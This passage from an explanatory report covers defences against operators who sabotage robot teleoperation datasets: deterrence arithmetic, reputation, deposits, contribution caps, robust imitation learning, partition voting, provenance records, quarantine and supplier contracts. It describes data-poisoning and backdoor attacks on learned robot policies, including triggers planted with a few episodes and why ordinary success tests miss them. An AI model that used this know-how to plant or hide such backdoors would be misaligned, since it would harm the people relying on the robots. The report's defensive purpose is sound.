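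Peer prediction is even harder to apply to operators. It compares two people's yes-or-no reports about the same unknown fact, such as whether a recording is harmful. An operator's demonstration creates a new fact instead of reporting an existing one, even when two operators put away the same cup. The supplier could turn a movement into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cup ended up near the edge, but if it can measure the cup's position, it doesn't need another operator's opinion.

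### When the threat of a loss deters sabotage

A supplier can also make sabotage costly. Let $d$ be the chance of detecting it, $L$ what the saboteur would then lose, and $G$ what they gain from outside. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, will not do it if

$$dL>G.$$

A 20% chance of losing $3,000 is an average loss of $600, which deters anyone who would gain less than that from sabotage. If the outsider pays only when the sabotage goes undetected, the saboteur receives $G$ with probability $1-d$, and the limit rises to $dL/(1-d)$, or $750.

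How much a sum matters to a worker depends on what they earn. At $20 an hour, $3,000 is 150 hours' pay. For the operators in Manila who earn $250 to $315 a month, it is about a year's pay. But most operators don't have $3,000 at stake. Someone in Manila who would need three months to find similar work stands to lose at most $945, and a 20% chance of losing that much deters only gains below $189. Low wages therefore make operators cheaper to bribe. Paying more than the going rate gives operators more to lose if they lose the job. An extra $4 an hour adds up to $3,000 over 750 hours.

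This kind of threat works best against people who cheat for pay, because they gain little from each shortcut and have to repeat it. Suppose reviewers watch 5% of recordings and recognise half of the bad ones, and a confirmed case costs the operator $3,000. A cheat who saves 50 cents' worth of effort on each of 100 bad demonstrations gains $50 and has a 92% chance of being caught. A saboteur who needs only three bad demonstrations, the number Bühler and Schutera used, has a 7% chance of being caught. The saboteur's expected loss is about $219, which a competitor might easily pay.

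Other saboteurs may not care about money. Somebody who believes that robots are destroying their community may be willing to lose their job to sabotage them. A state can pay its agent's wages and replace whatever the supplier takes away. If the agent works under a stolen identity, as the North Korean IT workers did, the person whose identity was stolen suffers the damage to reputation. In these cases, a larger $L$ achieves little, and the supplier has to rely on limiting access and finding the bad data.

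The threat of dismissal is weakest for operators who have resigned or whose contracts are about to end, because they have little or no future pay from the job to lose. Dismissal also works as a penalty only if misconduct is detected before the operator leaves.

### Reputation and new accounts

On Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rating is the share of submitted tasks that employers have accepted. Ho and colleagues call it a "de facto reputation score" because employers use it to decide who may do their tasks. Shah and Zhou, for example, required workers to have at least 100 completed tasks and 95% approval.

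An average like this changes more slowly as a contributor's record grows. Someone with 100 accepted tasks falls below 95% after six rejections, while someone with 10,000 can have 526 rejected and still qualify. A patient saboteur could build up a good record and then spoil hundreds of demonstrations without losing access. A rating based on the latest few hundred tasks would react faster, and a supplier should count serious incidents separately so that good work can't offset them.

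A bad reputation is also only a threat if the person can't start again. At RoboTurk's average length, 100 demonstrations take just over five hours. If opening a new account is easy, a contributor could replace a ruined rating built on 100 demonstrations with five hours of work. Even if newcomers weren't paid for those hours, they would lose about $103 at $20 an hour, and a 20% chance of that loss would only deter misconduct that gains them less than about $21.

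Suppliers can discourage people from replacing an account that has a bad reputation by giving newcomers lower pay or less important tasks for longer, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. Identity checks at registration let suppliers tie reputation to a person instead of an account, though a good reputation also makes an account more valuable to someone who wants to rent it.

### Punishing the wrong person

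Honest operators also get rejected. On Mechanical Turk, rejection means no pay and a lower rating, but fear of it seems to improve work. In the proofreading experiment, workers with no bonus who knew that finding one mistake would be enough to get paid found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without that guarantee. A supplier that never rejected anything would probably get more careless demonstrations.

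But a penalty that often hits honest people is a weak deterrent as well as an unfair one. Let $e$ be the chance that an honest operator is wrongly penalised. Honesty now has an expected cost of $eL$, so sabotage is the worse choice only if

$$(d-e)L>G.$$

If $e$, the chance of punishing an innocent operator, is 5%, the $3,000 penalty deters sabotage that gains the operator less than $450, instead of $600. An appeal process that cleared four out of five wrongly accused operators, and no guilty ones, would reduce $e$ to 1% and raise the limit to $570. Among 1,000 operators, ten of them saboteurs, the penalty without appeals would catch two saboteurs and punish about 50 innocent people. With appeals, it would still catch two saboteurs but punish only about ten innocent people.

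Wrongful rejection may also turn operators into saboteurs. An operator who has lost a week's pay because of a camera fault has a grievance, which increases $G$, and may have little left to lose, which reduces $L$. Both changes weaken the deterrent. Colleagues who hear about it may decide that careful work doesn't protect them either. No experiment has measured how often this leads to sabotage in teleoperation.

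Suppliers should decide separately whether to reject a recording and whether to punish the person who made it. They can leave a doubtful recording out of the training data and still pay for it. At $20 an hour, a recording of RoboTurk's average length costs about $1 in wages, so paying for 50 doubtful ones costs about $50. Suppliers should impose large penalties only if there is evidence of deliberate harm across several recordings, and the decision should be made by someone who doesn't benefit from the money saved.

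### Deposits and withheld pay

A deposit makes the loss more certain because the operator hands over money before starting and forfeits it if the supplier confirms sabotage. Unlike a threat to future wages, it still deters sabotage on the operator's last day. Shah and Zhou wrote in 2014 that crowdsourcing platforms let employers pay workers but not fine them, so the least a worker could earn was zero. With a deposit, a worker could end up losing money.

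The main problem with deposits is that most operators can't afford one large enough to deter sabotage. Few people who earn $300 a month can put down $3,000. A $50 deposit is more realistic, but with a 20% chance of detection it deters only sabotage worth less than $10 to the saboteur. High deposits would also exclude honest applicants without savings while admitting saboteurs with wealthy backers.

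If wages are withheld until inspectors have checked the work, the worker doesn't have to pay anything in advance. Two weeks' pay in Manila is about $125 to $158, which at the same detection rate deters misconduct that would gain the worker up to $32. But the worker still goes two weeks without pay and may have to borrow. In either case, a supplier that keeps forfeited money profits from accusing workers, so the money should go to an independent party.

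Asking the supplier for a deposit would make more sense, since the supplier has more money than its operators and could also poison the data itself. A buyer that orders 100 hours at Encord's top price of $1,000 an hour could hold back 10% of the bill, or $10,000, for six months. The supplier would then lose money if its operators' sabotage came to light, which would give it a reason to pay for better inspection but also a reason to hide any sabotage it found. The buyer could reduce that temptation by agreeing to release the full amount if the supplier reports the sabotage first and identifies every affected recording.

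## Limiting one contributor's influence and removing bad data

Even if a supplier reports sabotage promptly, the buyer may already have trained a policy on the recordings. The buyer can limit how much a few bad recordings affect a policy, and can keep records that allow it to remove those recordings later.

### Capping each person's share

A contribution cap limits how much one operator can add to a dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 episodes, a cap of 200 episodes limits each account to 0.2%. Someone with ten false accounts can still contribute 2%, so the cap's effectiveness depends on identity checks. The cap should count recorded time instead of episodes, because behaviour cloning gives every recorded moment the same weight. An operator who records 200 ten-minute episodes has more than three times the influence of one who records 200 episodes of RoboTurk's average length.

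A tight cap is expensive because it requires more operators. At RoboTurk's average episode length, an operator would reach a cap of 200 episodes after about ten hours, and the buyer would need at least 500 operators to fill the dataset. A larger team is also more likely to include a saboteur. If 1% of operators were saboteurs (an invented figure), a team of 50 would include at least one about 40% of the time, and a team of 500 would include one 99% of the time, although the expected share of saboteurs is the same in both. The cap stops one person from dominating the data, but it doesn't help against an attack that needs only a few recordings.

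Bühler and Schutera's attack needed only three. Similar findings on language models might suggest that 250 poisoned episodes are enough for a robot dataset of any size. If so, two accounts at the cap could supply them.

Keeping a contributor's share of the data small doesn't protect against bad recordings of a situation that nobody else recorded, and neither does giving those recordings less weight. A buyer might keep all 2,000 episodes from a prolific operator and multiply their terms in the training loss by 0.1. For a situation that only this operator recorded, that shrinks the whole loss without moving its minimum.

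It would be better to also cap each operator's share of the data for each kind of situation. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner bodies, suggests a similar rule for web data, under which a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. With a limit of 20% per situation, one operator could move a policy trained on squared error at most a fifth of the way from the good action to the bad one. But the situations are hard to recognise, because software that sorts episodes by task would group a scene with a strange box in the background with all the others.

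The NSA guidance also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. This could work against a backdoor only if the added recordings contained the trigger, which the buyer usually doesn't know. The guidance lists slightly altered copies of existing samples as one way to add data, but if the buyer copies every episode equally, the proportion of poisoned episodes stays the same.

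### Training methods that tolerate bad demonstrations

Behaviour cloning minimises an average, which a few extreme values can shift a long way. If eight of nine measurements equal 10 and the ninth equals 100, their mean is 20. If the measurements are split into three batches of three, two batches have a mean of 10 and the other has a mean of 40. The median of these three means, which statisticians call a median of means, is 10.

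Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, applied the idea to the training loss. Their method trains the policy $\pi$ against a rival policy $\pi'$. Let $\ell_j(\pi)$ be the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid o)$ over the recorded moments in batch $j$. The method looks for

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname{median}_{j}\big(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big).$$

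In each round, the software divides the recorded moments into new random batches, calculates how much worse $\pi$ predicts each batch than $\pi'$ does, and picks the batch with the median difference. It then adjusts $\pi$ to reduce that difference and $\pi'$ to increase it.

The batches have to be small. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the moments is corrupt, limiting each batch to $1/(3\varepsilon)$ moments ensures that no more than a third of the batches contain a corrupt one. This allows three moments per batch at 10% corruption and 33 at 1%. The buyer therefore needs a rough upper limit for $\varepsilon$ before training starts.

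Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and hopping robots, with demonstrations from trained computer players. They picked moments at random from a set of 60,000 and replaced the actions with extreme or random values. With up to 20% of the moments corrupted, the method scored nearly as well as behaviour cloning did on clean data. Ordinary behaviour cloning did far worse on the corrupted data. The running times were similar.

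In the experiment, each false action sat among many correct actions from similar situations, but a saboteur's recordings would not be scattered this way. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for an adversary who chooses which moments to corrupt, but it limits only the average error over situations that the expert visits. If the expert never meets the trigger, the policy could respond to it disastrously without raising that average. The proof also assumes that a single near-perfect expert produced all the honest data, whereas RoboTurk's users did the same task in many different ways.

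*SoK* (2025), a survey of security for humanoid robots, lists training that gives less weight to poisoned demonstrations as "directly applicable" to teleoperation logs that are vulnerable to attack. This is plausible for scattered errors, but its effectiveness against a backdoor would need to be tested with triggers.

Another method gives each demonstration its own weight. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, start from the idea that a demonstration which contradicts the others makes the policy less certain what to do. Entropy measures that uncertainty. For any set of weights, the method finds the most uncertain policy that still matches certain features of the weighted demonstrations. It then changes the weights to make that policy as certain as possible, which pushes the contradictory demonstrations towards zero. The weights $w_d$ must satisfy

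$$0\le w_d\le 1,\qquad \sum_d w_d=M,$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations the engineer believes are trustworthy.

In a grid of 25 squares, the method gave each correct demonstration a weight of 0.5 and each adversarial one a weight of zero. Yet the policy's accuracy was only 83%, compared with 100% when all the demonstrations were correct. This is puzzling, because a demonstration with no weight shouldn't affect the policy. In two standard control problems, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, the method still performed well when the researchers added an adversarial demonstration. Once the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, every method tested behaved almost at random.

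In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, a longer version of the work, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues also taught a real two-armed robot to make tea. In their example of an adversarial demonstration, the demonstrator adds neither water nor a tea bag. They have tired or inexpert demonstrators in mind, not people who hide what they are doing.

$M$ is hard to choose. If three of 100 demonstrations are bad and the engineer sets $M=98$, the weights of the 97 good ones can total at most 97, so the bad ones must receive the remaining 1. Setting $M=80$ allows the method to exclude all three, but it also discards at least 17 demonstrations' worth of good data, possibly from rare situations. Like ILEED, the method can miss a saboteur who is the only person to record a situation, because there are no other recordings of it to compare against.

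### Fifty models and a vote

Instead of trying to identify the bad recordings, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how many models they can reach. They divide the training data into $k$ separate groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then, apart from a rule for ties, the result survives any change to as many as

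$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

models. Suppose 50 models vote 32 for one action and 13 for the runner-up. In the worst case, nine changed models all move from the winner to the runner-up, and the vote becomes 23 to 22. A tenth could reverse it.

Levine and Feizi assign each image to a group by a fixed calculation on the image. For robot data, a buyer could use the operator's ID number instead. All of one person's recordings would then go to the same group, and that person could change only one vote, however many episodes they recorded. False accounts weaken this protection because one person's accounts can land in different groups. Ten accounts assigned at random to 50 groups have a 38% chance of landing in ten different ones. The buyer could also put everyone from the same site in one group, so that colleagues who collude could change only one vote between them.

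The closest precedent for grouping by person is in federated learning, where many clients train a model together without pooling their data. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains each model on a random subset of the clients, and these subsets overlap. If ten of 500 operators were malicious, about 18% of ten-person subsets would contain at least one of them. With 50 people per subset, the share would rise to about 66%, and the models trained only on honest operators' data could be outvoted.

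Small groups give each model less to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images. The fourth column shows how many added or removed training images the vote can withstand for at least half of the test images. The last column is the training time for one model multiplied by the number of models.

| Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Total training time |
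|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – | 300 minutes |

With 1,000 models, the vote was right for fewer than half the images even without an attack, so there is no figure for that case. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each part of the data.

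Training 50 models need not take 50 times as much computation as training one, because each is trained on a fiftieth of the data. Running them is the larger problem for a robot, which would need 50 predictions before each movement.

Levine and Feizi raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 90.9% by letting 50 models share visual features learned from all the images without their labels. That version protects only against false labels. A robot company could similarly start all its models from one pre-trained policy, but a saboteur's recordings in the pre-training data could then affect every model's vote. Shared statistics can also let one group's data affect models trained on other groups. Levine and Feizi found that the published design they built on scaled every group's images with constants computed from the full dataset, and they corrected it.

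Voting can also protect against backdoors, because models trained without the poisoned recordings should not have learned the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says this holds only if the trigger does not work on a model trained on clean data. Bühler and Schutera's trigger word made even a clean policy fail more often, so it might also make a vote among clean policies fail more often.

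### Voting on movements

A robot's actions follow one another, so a single wrong vote can take the arm into a position from which later votes also go wrong. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded attempts and their rewards. It assigns whole recordings to groups, and offers one guarantee that poisoning will not change the action in a particular situation and another that the total reward over an episode will not fall below a certain level. The second guarantee requires a search through the actions that poisoning could cause.

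Wu and colleagues also count votes from recent moments. Suppose the leading action is ahead by only 24 to 19 now, but was ahead of the same rival by 32 to 13 and 35 to 9 in the previous two moments. The current vote alone withstands two changed models. The three votes together give a lead of 50, and each changed model can reduce that by at most two per moment, or six in total, so the combined vote withstands eight. This works when the right action changes slowly. A robot that has to stop suddenly would react more slowly, because the earlier votes were for continuing to move.

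Wu and colleagues' policies choose from a fixed list of actions, but a robot arm's commands are usually continuous numbers. Fifty models will output 50 slightly different commands, so none wins a majority. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) uses the median output instead. Suppose 40 of 50 models put the gripper between 10 and 12 cm above the table, five put it lower, and five put it higher. Changing any 19 models cannot move the median out of that range. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that this reduction from regression to classification works for voting methods in general.

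This guarantee covers one number at a time, but a movement has several. If one model outputs a movement of 1 cm to the right, another 1 cm forwards and a third 1 cm up, the median in each direction is zero, so the arm stays still even though every model's output would have moved it. The median also shares the mean's problem when honest operators pass an obstacle on different sides, because with an even split it usually lies halfway between the two routes.

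For now, partition voting looks more practical for decisions with only a few possible answers, such as which object to pick up or whether to stop. Nobody seems to have tested it on teleoperation data grouped by operator.

### Records that make removal possible

The buyer has to find a person's recordings before it can remove them, so each episode needs a permanent record of the operator's number, the robot, the site, the time and the reviewer who accepted it. The record should also list the firms that handled the episode and the training runs that used it.

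The NSA guidance recommends keeping such histories in a cryptographically signed ledger where people can add entries but can't change old ones. Anyone who revises the data signs the new version. An edited file, even one that was only cropped or resized, becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the engineers abort the run and audit the database. Like a signed fingerprint of each recording, the ledger exposes tampering but doesn't detect bad demonstrations.

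Records also have to track other products made from the data. The guidance warns that bad data can compromise models built on top of the model that learned from it. A buyer that pre-trained a model on a suspect recording has to trace every policy later built from that model, along with any artificial episodes that a world model generated from the recording.

### Quarantine and tracing

When a reviewer confirms a harmful episode, the buyer should take policies trained on it off risky work or go back to an earlier version. The buyer should then move the operator's recordings to storage that training software can't read. Deleting them would destroy evidence needed to find accomplices, so the NSA guidance that suspicious data "should not be stored" makes more sense as advice to keep such data out of the training database.

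The supplier can then widen the search from the operator to related accounts by repeating its checks for false accounts and looking for people who often worked the same shifts. It should also recheck other work accepted by the reviewer who accepted the harmful episode. Software can search the whole dataset for the object, starting position or odd phrase that appeared in that episode, which could expose an accomplice who has no recorded connection with the operator.

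A wide quarantine can remove a lot of honest work. In the set of 100,000 episodes, one account at the cap contributes 200, but a site with 60 such accounts contributes 12,000, or 12% of the data. The buyer could hold back the whole site's recordings and release them as reviewers clear them. Operators should still receive their pay in the meantime.

### Retraining and comparing the policies

The safest way to remove the suspect data's influence is to retrain without it, starting from a version of the model that was never trained on it. Keeping dated copies of the model saves the buyer from starting over each time. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations, as in RoboCrowd, is cheaper but may leave a backdoor in place. With partition voting, the buyer needs to retrain only the model whose group contained the operator.

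The buyer then compares the old policy with the new one. An ordinary success test is a poor way to do this, as Kalra and colleagues found when their poisoned and clean driving policies scored almost the same. For example, a policy might succeed in 90% of ordinary trials but always fail when a certain box is on the table. If the box appears in 1% of scenes, the policy's overall success rate is 89.1%. The buyer would need roughly 18,000 trials of each policy to have a good chance of detecting the difference from 90%. If the box never appears in the test room, running more trials won't reveal the failure.

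Ten trials of each policy would normally be enough to compare them if the box were on the table every time. Engineers should therefore test each candidate trigger from the quarantined recordings, including objects, starting positions and unusual words. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* counts successes with the trigger separately for this kind of comparison. Its attack changes only one step of a demonstration, such as a grasp, and puts the trigger in a part of the workspace that the task doesn't use.

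Software can narrow the search by feeding the same recorded observations $o$ to both policies and measuring

$$D(o)=\lVert\pi_{\text{old}}(o)-\pi_{\text{new}}(o)\rVert .$$

If the old policy learned a harmful response from the suspect data, $D$ should be unusually large in scenes that resemble the suspect recordings. Any two training runs differ somewhat, so the buyer needs a control policy trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen honest episodes. The buyer also needs trials on a real robot, because predictions alone did not reveal the damage from Bühler and Schutera's single poisoned episode.

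If the new policy still responds to the trigger, more poisoned episodes probably remain, and the search has to continue. Meanwhile, the buyer could use the run-time defence in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. It learns from clean demonstrations which parts of the scene matter for the task, then alters suspicious areas elsewhere in the image before passing it to the policy. This could hide a trigger such as a box in a corner, but not one in the starting position, the instruction or the cup that the robot has to lift.

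The NSA guidance treats abrupt changes in performance as a sign of an attack and slow ones as a sign of data drift, the gradual change in what a system encounters. This rule may work for crude sabotage, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet or an operator who slowly makes the data worse.

### What a supplier's contract should require

The buyer can do very little to limit one contributor's influence or remove bad data without the supplier's records, and it has the most power to demand them before signing the contract. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, sets out a taxonomy of attacks that the buyer can use as a starting point. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy classifies attacks partly by whether the attacker targets a system's availability, integrity or privacy. In those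 terms, making a robot bad at its job is an attack on availability, and planting a backdoor is an attack on integrity. A contract that requires notice only of a "data breach" might cover stolen recordings, which are a privacy matter, but not poisoned ones.

The NSA guidance advises buyers to seek a formal certificate that a dataset is free from *known* compromised data, but a supplier that never looks for sabotage can truthfully sign one. The guidance also says that data curators should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence that the methods work. For teleoperation, the evidence could include how many planted test episodes the reviewers caught. The guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence firms, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it, but a robotics startup may not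 belong to any of these groups.

Audit rights let the buyer check the supplier's claims. For example, the buyer could ask for the full records of 60 randomly chosen episodes. If 5% of all records are missing or false, the buyer has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Audit rights should also cover site visits and the original recordings, because a supplier that edits files can also write false records to match.

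Suppliers should name every subcontractor that recruits operators, employs them or handles their recordings, and bind each one to the same terms. Operator numbers must stay the same through every handover, so no firm may renumber the files. If suppliers object that their recruiters are a trade secret, an independent auditor could hold the list and open it only after an incident.

The supplier should notify the buyer once it reasonably suspects an incident, because proof may take weeks and the buyer could begin another training run in the meantime. The contract might allow two days for a first notice listing the affected episode and operator numbers, and longer for an explanation. It should also require the supplier to keep its records for as long as the buyer uses any policy trained on the data.

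Suppliers' public statements, such as the Objectways founder's estimate of how much footage is usable, are mostly about ordinary quality. A buyer can't tell from them whether a supplier could trace a saboteur's other recordings. The buyer could test this before signing by picking one old episode and asking the supplier for everything else the same person recorded.
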